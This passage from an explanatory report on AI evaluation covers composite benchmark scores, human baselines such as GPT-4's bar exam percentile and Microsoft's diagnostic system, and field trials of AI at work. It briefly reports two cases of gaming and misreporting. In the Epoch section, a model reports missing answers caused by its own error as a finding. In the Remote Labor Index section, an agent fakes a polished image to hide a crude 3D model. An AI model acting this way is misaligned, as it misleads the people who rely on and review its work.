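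In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used the same leaderboard but reached a different conclusion. They compared six possible structures using models' answers to individual questions from all six of its benchmarks, and preferred one with a strong general factor plus a smaller factor for each benchmark. The general factor, which they regard as real, remained stable when they sampled different questions and rose reliably with model size.

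The two studies used different questions and different statistical assumptions, and either could explain the disagreement. The thousands of entries are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent models would be, because many are slightly altered versions of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues tried to correct for this.

### Whether tests of paid work measure something else

Some newer benchmarks imitate paid work, so a good score on one sounds more relevant to an employer than a good score on a science quiz. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether four of these "economic" benchmarks measure anything that a general score misses. They include GDPval, in which judges compare models' work on professional tasks, and a test of banking workflows. The data came from the company Artificial Analysis, which had run these four benchmarks and eight others itself. Its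 July 2026 snapshot had 421 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings), and the main analyses used the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds in advance.

Zhu first tested whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own by comparing the strength of each factor with what random numbers produce in a table of the same size. The first factor scored 9.53, well above its threshold of 1.79, but the second scored only 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Adjusting for release date still left only one factor, so by this test the economic benchmarks don't measure anything distinct.

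In a second test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted the models' scores on it from the other eleven. Release date and other basic facts about a model explained 46% of the variation. A simple average of the eleven scores explained 77%, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average was a small improvement, but its 95% interval excluded zero. By this test, a single number leaves out some useful information.

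These results are compatible because a second factor has to be strong to stand out from chance among 96 configurations, while a much weaker pattern can still improve a prediction slightly. Three factors also improved predictions of the eight academic and technical benchmarks, by at least as much on average. The missing information is therefore not specific to paid work, and the study gives little support to the claim that economic benchmarks measure a separate ability.

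Zhu reports that the predictive result held for the two linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed for two methods based on decision trees. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the eleven used to predict it, so the study doesn't show how well academic tests alone predict the economic ones.

Zhu recommends both tests to anyone who launches a benchmark and says it measures something new. The claim has support if the benchmark forms its own factor and about three factors predict its scores better than an average does. A benchmark that fails both tests is probably measuring the same general progress as other benchmarks. Zhu also advises buyers to compare models released at about the same time, because a ranking of models released months apart mostly follows their release dates.

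### Rankings and absolute scores

Fodor argues in the sceptical survey that benchmark scores are highly unsuitable as a measure of general competence, because developers train for the benchmarks and altered tests reveal failures that the scores don't show. Averaging scores into a composite partly addresses this objection, because errors specific to one benchmark, such as a faulty answer key or a confusing format, tend to cancel out. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the benchmarks share, and if developers train for all of them, the composite rises too. Fodor's objection is strong against treating a composite as a measure of general intelligence, but weaker against using it to predict results on other benchmarks.

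The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends using benchmarks for the narrower purpose of ranking models. In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he acknowledges that researchers overfit to benchmarks and that the scores are especially deceptive when used to compare people with machines. Yet benchmarks have driven progress, and in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems he attributes this to their use for ranking.

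The evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated image recognition research in the 2010s. Models' accuracy on ImageNet didn't carry over to other collections, even similar ones, but their ranking mostly did. Researchers also built a deliberately different collection, ImageNot, from noisy web data. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

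Hardt does not extend this finding to language models. They train on different and mostly undisclosed data, so a worse model may rank higher because it has had more practice at the task. He suggests giving every model the same practice material before the test. Composite scores add another difficulty, which he compares to the problems of voting systems.

An invented example shows how adding models to a comparison can reverse the order of two models already in it. Model X comes first on two tests and second on a third, while model Y comes second on the first two and first on the third. X leads with an average rank of 1.33 to Y's 1.67. Two weak models then join the comparison. They come last on the first two tests but beat X, though not Y, on the third, where X drops to fourth. X's average rank is now 2 and Y's is still 1.67, so Y leads, although neither model's answers have changed. The ECI's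 order can also change with the choice of benchmarks, even though it doesn't average ranks.

Hardy and colleagues found that models ranked in a similar order on the general factor and the leaderboard, with a correlation of 0.86. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did. A composite is therefore least reliable for identifying the best model, which is its most common use.

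### Reporting the profile

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose reporting where a model is strong and where it is weak. They work at Google DeepMind, but the views are their own. They use "jaggedness" to mean that a model's abilities are uneven compared with people's. For example, a model may perform at an expert level on some hard tasks but fail at some tasks most people find easy.

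For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. They cap the result, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score can't dominate. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5:

(13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99.

On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the model scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which gives −1.02. The model was far better than people at the mathematics and clearly worse at the puzzles, but the average of the two results, 0.49, would suggest that it was slightly better overall.

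Morris and colleagues also define a jaggedness index, the standard deviation of these results across tasks. It fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, mostly because the newer model was much better at the puzzles. They offer these two-task figures only as an illustration, and both models are now old. Like other composites, the index depends on the choice of tasks. A model that is equally bad at everything also gets the best possible score, zero. The cap can make a model look more even than it is, since a result of 10 would count as 3.

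The profile is more useful than the index, but someone has to choose its categories. Morris and colleagues suggest cognitive abilities, practical skills or the tasks for which people actually use AI. A list of practical skills would help a buyer most, but it could have thousands of entries. The meaning of a result also depends on the human baseline. People who enter mathematics competitions are not average adults, so a result of zero means something different on AIME than on the puzzles.

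### What a composite score is good for

A composite score can roughly rank models that are far apart and predict results on tests like those it includes. Ho and colleagues checked their capability scores against METR's time horizons, which come from a separate set of tasks. The scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. A few benchmarks explained more of it than the composite did, but they had far fewer models in common with METR's data.

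A model's ECI alone is enough to make a reasonable guess at its score on a new coding benchmark. Its scores on other coding tests should improve the guess, because models from different developers have different strengths. For the same reason, a lead of a few ECI points is a poor basis for choosing between two models for a particular job.

A composite score is much weaker evidence for claims about abilities that none of its benchmarks require. The factor is "general" only across the tests in the analysis, and a model could lead on all twelve of Zhu's benchmarks and still be unable to run a project for a month. A high score or a strong common factor also doesn't establish that a single ability produces the results. To show that, researchers would have to rule out the other causes, for instance by training models of the same size on different data and checking whether their scores still rise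 and fall together.

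## Checking comparisons with human experts

Composite scores compare models with one another, but the claims that get the most attention compare them with people. In 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. In 2025, Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system was more than four times as accurate as experienced doctors on difficult cases. Claims like these compare the machine's score with a measurement of people's performance, called the human baseline, which can affect the result just as much.

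### What to ask about the people

Readers often can't tell how evaluators obtained a human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports on 101 benchmarks that test models on images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit, so readers can't tell whether the other 48 had a limit.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and what resources they had. Developers who have no baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as expert judgement. Much the same questions apply in any field:

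- Which people were they? "Expert" can mean a professor, a recent graduate, or someone who passed a short screening quiz.
- How many took part? If ten experts average 60% and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for the average runs from about 49% to 71%. A model that scores 68% has beaten those ten on average, but not necessarily experts in general.
- How did the evaluators find and pay them? A flat fee per task rewards speed, while a bonus for correct answers rewards care.
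- What tools and how much time did they have? Time matters most when it is the thing being measured, as when METR times people on software tasks.
- Who marked the answers, and did the markers know which ones came from the machine?
- Is the model compared with the average expert, the best one, or a team?
- Do these experts do this task at work?

The right baseline depends on the claim. Someone who says a system could replace a specialist needs to compare it with specialists who have their usual tools. For a claim about what people and machines can do from memory, it makes sense to test both without tools.

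### The bar exam

GPT-4 took a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Half of the marks are for multiple-choice questions and half for essays. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, and most of these states require 270 to pass. OpenAI placed this score around the 90th percentile, meaning about 90% of test-takers did worse.

The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, and Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI's technical report gives no source for the figure. The most likely source he found was a footnote mentioning an online percentile chart, in an early draft by the researchers who had given GPT-4 the exam. A chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

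Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. The middle candidate in the charts Martínez used scored about 264 in February and 282 in July, so the same score ranks higher in February. He calculated where GPT-4 would stand in other groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
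|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers and marks are the same in every row. The last row follows from the one above it. Martínez estimated that 31% of first-time candidates score below the pass mark of 270 and 62% score below GPT-4. Its percentile among those who passed is therefore

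(0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.45.

His abstract gives 48th instead, the value in his conversion table for a score of 300. These are estimates, because he had to assume that scores follow a bell curve and work out its width from New York pass rates.

In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez prefers to compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates, or with those who passed if the percentile is meant to rank it against actual lawyers. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who tested GPT-4 rejected his conclusion. But their main finding was that GPT-4 had passed, and Martínez accepts that only wildly inaccurate essay marks could overturn it.

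He does question those marks. The researchers graded the essays themselves, without the official marking guide or the training that bar examiners receive, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. They compared the essays with "good" answers published by the state of Maryland, but the marks those answers received are unknown. Independent lawyers then marked samples blind and gave the same or higher marks, though apparently they didn't have the official guide either. If the true essay score were only 9 points lower, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-time candidates.

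The model's score can also change with the prompt. When prompts included worked examples, GPT-4's multiple-choice score rose from 158 to 164, which would put it at the 87th percentile of first-time candidates on that half of the exam. With a minimal prompt, its score fell to 150, which would put it at the 64th percentile.

OpenAI had called its percentiles conservative, which was wrong for the bar exam. But the 15th percentile comes from comparing GPT-4's informally marked exam essays with those of people who had just passed. They had little reason to aim for more than a pass, since a higher score brings almost no professional benefit. The figure therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4 wrote worse legal documents than 85% of lawyers. The claim that GPT-4 would have passed the bar exam is less impressive than the claim that it scored in the top 10%, but it is much better supported.

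### Microsoft's diagnostic system

King and Nori (2025) made the claim about doctors in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, an announcement on Microsoft's website. It introduced MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays five doctors with different roles. For example, one doctor ranks the possible diagnoses, and another looks for evidence against the top-ranked one.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built the test from 304 teaching cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system or doctor sees two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the answers. It invents plausible results for tests that the file doesn't mention, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong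 one to order. Another model marks the final diagnosis using a guide written by doctors.

The human baseline came from 21 doctors in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked on the 56 newest cases, about 36 each, and got 19.9% right on average. The best doctor got 41%. MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3 model, got about 80% of all 304 cases right, or 85.5% when several simulated panels worked on each case.

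Chance can't explain a gap of 60 points. Memorisation probably doesn't explain it either, since most of the 56 newest cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the older ones. The answers were marked by o3, which might have favoured a system built on o3. But when Microsoft's doctors marked 112 of the diagnoses themselves, they disagreed with o3's marks on only five, and thought four of those marks were too strict.

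The doctors' working conditions are a bigger problem. Nori and colleagues did not let them use search engines, medical websites or language models. They had a good reason, because the cases are online and a doctor could have looked up the answers, but it means the comparison was with doctors working from memory. The doctors had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they averaged under 12 minutes per case on cases chosen for their difficulty.

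The doctors were also all generalists, 17 of them in primary care. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer and sends the patient to an oncologist has done the job properly, but fails this test unless they can name the cancer. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask whether such systems should be compared with one doctor or with a whole hospital team. A clinic with no specialists nearby might reasonably compare the system with a generalist, but that baseline is too weak for a large hospital.

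The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* raised another objection, that the test was about "finding zebras, not recognising horses". Medical students learn that hoofbeats usually mean horses, so they should consider common illnesses before rare ones. None of the 304 patients was healthy, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 patients with some symptom have a rare disease. A system that finds 4 of them but wrongly diagnoses a rare disease in 2% of the rest will raise about 24 alarms, about 20 of them false. It would still score 80% on a test made up only of the rare cases.

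### The study in *Science*

Microsoft changed the comparison before the work appeared in the journal *Science* in October 2026, which the company announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Some doctors could now use textbooks and search the internet. The researchers also added cases from US emergency departments, which are closer to ordinary practice. Park (2026), in *Better than doctors*, a Korean news report, gives results both with and without reference materials:

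| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard, doctors without references | 83% | 22% |
| Very hard, doctors with references | 83% | 36% |
| Emergency | 80% | 47% |

If the doctors in the first two rows were otherwise alike, reference materials narrowed the 61-point gap by 14 points. The objection about resources was therefore correct, but the lack of them accounted for less than a quarter of the gap. Some doctors may have found the published cases online, but that would have raised the doctors' score, so it can't explain the system's lead.

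The emergency cases partly answer the objection about rare diagnoses. The system still beat the doctors by 33 points on these cases, although its accuracy was 1.7 times theirs rather than "more than four times". These patients had been admitted to hospital, according to Park, so the cases still leave out people a doctor would examine and send home.

Syzov (2026) points out in a Ukrainian news report, *Microsoft says its AI outperforms doctors' diagnoses in difficult cases*, that the comparison again left out specialists and teams. The patients were also still simulated. A real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly, and a real test takes time and can harm the patient. The doctors also lacked what they normally learn from seeing and examining someone.

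Syzov also reports how much of the result came from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the hard cases right, and MAI-DxO added only about four points. With the newer GPT-5.5, MAI-DxO raised accuracy from 72% to almost 87%. It made little difference on the emergency cases with either model. The evidence that AI beats generalists on these exercises is therefore strong, but most of the accuracy comes from the models, which any hospital could use without Microsoft's system.

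The size of the lead also depends on the test. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate study in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases and doctors in 55%, a lead of 12 points rather than 33. The model was given the patient's profile and history, whereas in Microsoft's test the system had to ask for information. The cases and marking also differed.

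News reports varied in how much of this they kept. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described the tool as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, which matches the study. A Gizmodo headline called it more than twice as good at diagnosing diseases as doctors, leaving out both "general" and "complex". The article itself, Yildirim's *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good* (2026), does mention difficult cases and reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said clinical testing must come before any real use.

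Microsoft is starting a study with a Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. Patients will receive their usual care, those who agree will also talk to the system, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. The study would use real patients instead of simulated ones and include the specialists the hospital normally consults. Finding out whether doctors treat patients better when they use such a system requires separate trials of people working with AI.

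### Exams designed for people

Even with a perfect human baseline, exams are a limited comparison because they leave out most of what the job requires. Exam writers omit skills that almost every candidate already has, since testing them would take up time without separating good candidates from bad ones. No bar exam checks whether a candidate will remember next week what a client said today, or will notice that two letters concern the same dispute.

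When an exam leaves some abilities untested, the omission usually matters little if the test-taker is a person. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people who pass also have the untested abilities. An employer can then treat a pass as good evidence of those abilities. But the 95% figure applies only to people, because machines learned in a different way and may have passed without the abilities that people bring to the exam.

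GPT-4's exam results in 2023 show that abilities can combine differently in a machine than in a person. Among first-time bar exam candidates, it scored at about the 79th percentile on the multiple-choice questions and the 42nd on the essays, although people who do well on one half probably tend to do well on the other. OpenAI placed it between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on an English literature exam for secondary-school students, a result that would be very unlikely for a law graduate with the same bar score.

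HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues. The models they tested were highly accurate at final diagnoses but worse at differential diagnosis, or listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Patients would expect a doctor who names the right disease to have considered the plausible alternatives. Part of the difference may be that a complete list is harder to get right than a single answer, for doctors as well as models.

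Martínez makes the related argument that GPT-4 effectively takes a closed-book exam "open-book" because it learned from so much text. This is a better objection to what people infer from the result than to the fairness of the exam, since human candidates also rely on what they have memorised. A person who spends years learning a large body of law usually learns to reason about it too, but a model may learn the law without gaining as much skill in legal reasoning.

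A model may still have the abilities that an exam leaves untested. A poor exam result also doesn't prove that it would be bad at the job, since a model that fails a literature exam may still summarise contracts well. An employer who wants to rely on a model's exam result has to list the abilities that examiners assume human candidates already have, and test the model for them directly. For a legal assistant, one test would be to give the model a case file that grows over several weeks, leave out an important document, and check whether the model requests it.

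## Comparing test scores with results in real work

Even with a clean test and a fair human baseline, a high score can be a poor guide to what happens when people use a model at work. Suppose all 400 solved tasks in SWE-bench Verified are genuine fixes. The score still wouldn't show a company whether its programmers finish more work with the model than without it.

### What tests leave out

Test tasks differ from ordinary work in at least four ways:

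- The instructions are tidy. An employee often gets a vague request and has to find out what the sender wants.
- The marking is mechanical. Nobody asks whether the next programmer will understand the code.
- There is no existing context. The model starts every task as a newcomer, while someone who has worked on a project for years knows rules that nobody wrote down.
- There is no person in the loop. The question arrives complete and the first answer counts. At work, somebody has to describe the problem, judge the answer and act on it.

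Test conditions can also make a score too low. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that an agent may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out software) or a limit on how many requests it can send. A colleague could clear either obstacle in a minute. Nobody can tell from the score alone which way it misleads, so researchers have to observe something closer to the work itself. They have four main methods:

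| Method | Cost and speed | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised uplift study: chance decides who works with AI, or on which tasks | Months of participants' paid time | Whether AI changed the results of these people on these tasks | Results with newer models or more practised users |
| Expert review: specialists judge finished work | Cheaper and quicker, but needs scarce specialists | Whether the work is acceptable | Whether using AI saves anyone time |
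| Paid projects: an agent attempts jobs that clients paid people to do | Computing costs, plus human judges for every result | How often the agent can deliver a whole job alone | How much it helps a person doing the job |
| Long open-ended trial: an agent works on one large task in a real setting | Days or weeks per run, then close reading of the records | That a system can do something at all | How often it would succeed, or which model is better |

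### METR's trial with experienced programmers

The best-known uplift study of programming is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Its participants were 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

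The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Defining the tasks before the coin toss matters because AI can lead people to write longer code or split one job into several. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, and those counts can rise without anyone getting more done.

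The trial ran from February to June 2025. When the coin toss allowed AI, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could also choose not to use AI. Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

(average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

after adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and the result were:

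| Source | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The programmers took 19% longer with AI and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. The 95% interval, from 2% to 39% longer, comes close to including no effect, so the trial is much better evidence against the predicted speed-up than for a slowdown of any particular size.

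Screen recordings showed that programmers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects (1.1 million lines of code on average) and how well the programmers already knew them. They called this analysis speculative because 16 people are too few to test so many explanations.

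Several of those causes would be absent in other settings. A programmer who is new to a project, or starting a small one, has more to gain from an assistant that can read code quickly. Becker and colleagues warned that their result did not mean AI fails to help most programmers, so anyone who cites it to claim that AI slows programmers down in general is also going beyond the evidence.

Another objection is that the programmers hadn't learned to use the tools, since only 44% had used Cursor before. But those who had slowed down by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. The study doesn't show whether several hundred hours of practice would have helped.

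### The selection problem in the second trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Unlike the first trial, the results published in February suggested that AI saved programmers time (METR, 2026). The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.

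Neither result rules out AI having no effect, but METR was mainly concerned that the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. More programmers were refusing to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI.

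A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks where it helps most. In an invented example, a programmer has ten tasks. Eight of them take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 19.2, a saving of about two-thirds. If the programmer submits only the first eight tasks to the trial, the measured saving will be 5%.

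METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some programmers didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, so they couldn't say how long either had taken. METR concluded that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more.

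An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to account for the missing tasks and programmers and estimated a speed-up of 20%. It used assumptions that favoured a high figure, to see how much selection could matter, and did not offer 20% as a best guess.

METR is now changing the design, but each alternative has drawbacks. Shorter trials with higher pay would keep more people in the trial, but cost more per hour. Fixed tasks would stop participants from holding tasks back, but participants would no longer be doing their own work. Having each person use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from picking tasks to suit the rules. But people who dislike working without AI would be even less likely to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

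Questionnaires cost much less than trials. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they remembered the first trial. After that trial, self-reports are weak evidence that people really work three times as fast, though the trial is also weak evidence about tools released a year later.

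### Expert review of finished work

Expert review avoids the selection problem because it doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In METR's study, the main example in software, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models, dating from mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

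The maintainers gave a reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the problem, some broke other parts of the program, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix shifted as models improved. Claude Opus 4 had few more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only matters of code quality. METR also had maintainers look at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they found an acceptable fix for only one of those issues. In this sample, then, the automatic marking was mostly wrong in the models' favour. (OpenAI's audit found many tests that were too strict, but it looked only at tasks that a model kept failing.)

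The rate at which maintainers accepted the work also rose more slowly than the test scores, with a difference of 9.6 percentage points a year. That difference would matter a lot to anyone extending the trend in scores, but the evidence for it is weak. It was not significant at the usual 5% level, and it more than halved when METR counted only models that had been the best when they were released.

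The models got no second attempt, but METR made the review more lenient than real life in one respect by telling the maintainers to overlook a lack of tests, which they would normally require.

Reviews can also cover many occupations besides programming. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on over 6,000 tasks drawn from the US government's list of what people do in their jobs. They found that AI had mostly improved gradually across many kinds of task, rather than suddenly mastering a few. They included only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, so a high rating is little evidence of how well AI would do the rest of an occupation.

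A small organisation can also test models on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that staff at Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the output by the standards they apply to employees. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average.

This doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work, because all of those outputs would have needed correction. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. A manager who saw only the finished report might not have noticed the mistake. On the other hand, an average over the remaining tasks leaves out one of the clearest successes. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task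 from the set because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that task.

### Virology questions and laboratory work

The gap between test scores and real results can be wider when a person has to carry out the model's advice. By 2025, leading models outscored experts on several written biology tests, including questions about virology, which raised fears that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. The tests could not show whether a novice would get any further in the laboratory with a model's help.

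Between June and August 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Both groups spent eight weeks on the same tasks, and the assessors didn't know which group each sample came from. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

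This result leaves open whether AI made a difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. So few people in either group succeeded that the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI greatly reducing the success rate or raising it to about two and a half times that of the internet group. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with such low success rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

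Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks, including those outside the core set. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A moderate benefit is therefore quite possible, but a tenfold one is very unlikely for these people and models. They cautioned against treating the result as an upper limit on the risk, because the models and people's skill in using them were both changing quickly.

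*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based tasks, had a very different result. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and over 17% for those who also had AI. The study's headline figure, "4.16×", is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI. Models clearly helped novices answer questions, but the laboratory trial, which had different participants and tasks, did not establish that such help carries over to physical work.

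### Medical questions and patients' decisions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a similar comparison in medicine. Doctors wrote ten short scenarios in which someone falls ill at home. The 1,298 participants, all UK residents, had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024, or to use whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search.

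Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a model were worse at naming a relevant condition than those without one, and no better at choosing what to do.

The transcripts show where accuracy was lost. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because users left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and only seven of those users supplied more later. Users then failed to use many of the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were hardly more accurate than the models' suggestions.

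Replacing the trial with exam questions or simulated patients would not have revealed this. Bean and colleagues picked 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% in the trial. When they replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results corresponded only weakly to the real ones. The evidence for Microsoft's diagnostic system has the same weakness, because its patients were also simulated.

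Defenders of the technology have good reasons not to apply the 34.5% to current products. The models were well out of date when the study appeared in February 2026, and a newer one might ask better questions and give one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. The participants were also acting out a written scenario, and people may describe their own pain more fully. But a higher exam score wouldn't show that people get better results with a newer model, because exam scores failed to predict the results in this study. The trial would have to be repeated with the new model.

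### Paid freelance projects

When a claim is that AI can replace people instead of helping them, it makes sense to test the AI working alone. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the same instructions and files that professionals had received for paid freelance jobs. According to Epoch AI's summary, also titled *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. They represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. Scale AI, which created the benchmark with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports a median of about 11.5 hours and $200 per project.

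Human judges compare each result with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

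The increase is large, but not all of it comes from the models. The newer agents ran in better harnesses, in which a second agent criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because its developer charges more for the same amount of text.

Claude Fable 5's first published score was slightly higher. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives it as 16.1% and explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. Even if the model had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6%, well ahead of the others. A score of 15.8% on 240 projects has a margin of error of about 4.6 points either way, so these differences matter little.

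Because human judges are expensive, the Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with an AI judge. After being tuned on older models, the AI judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges, and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the actual 3D model was crude. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which agents are still bad at.

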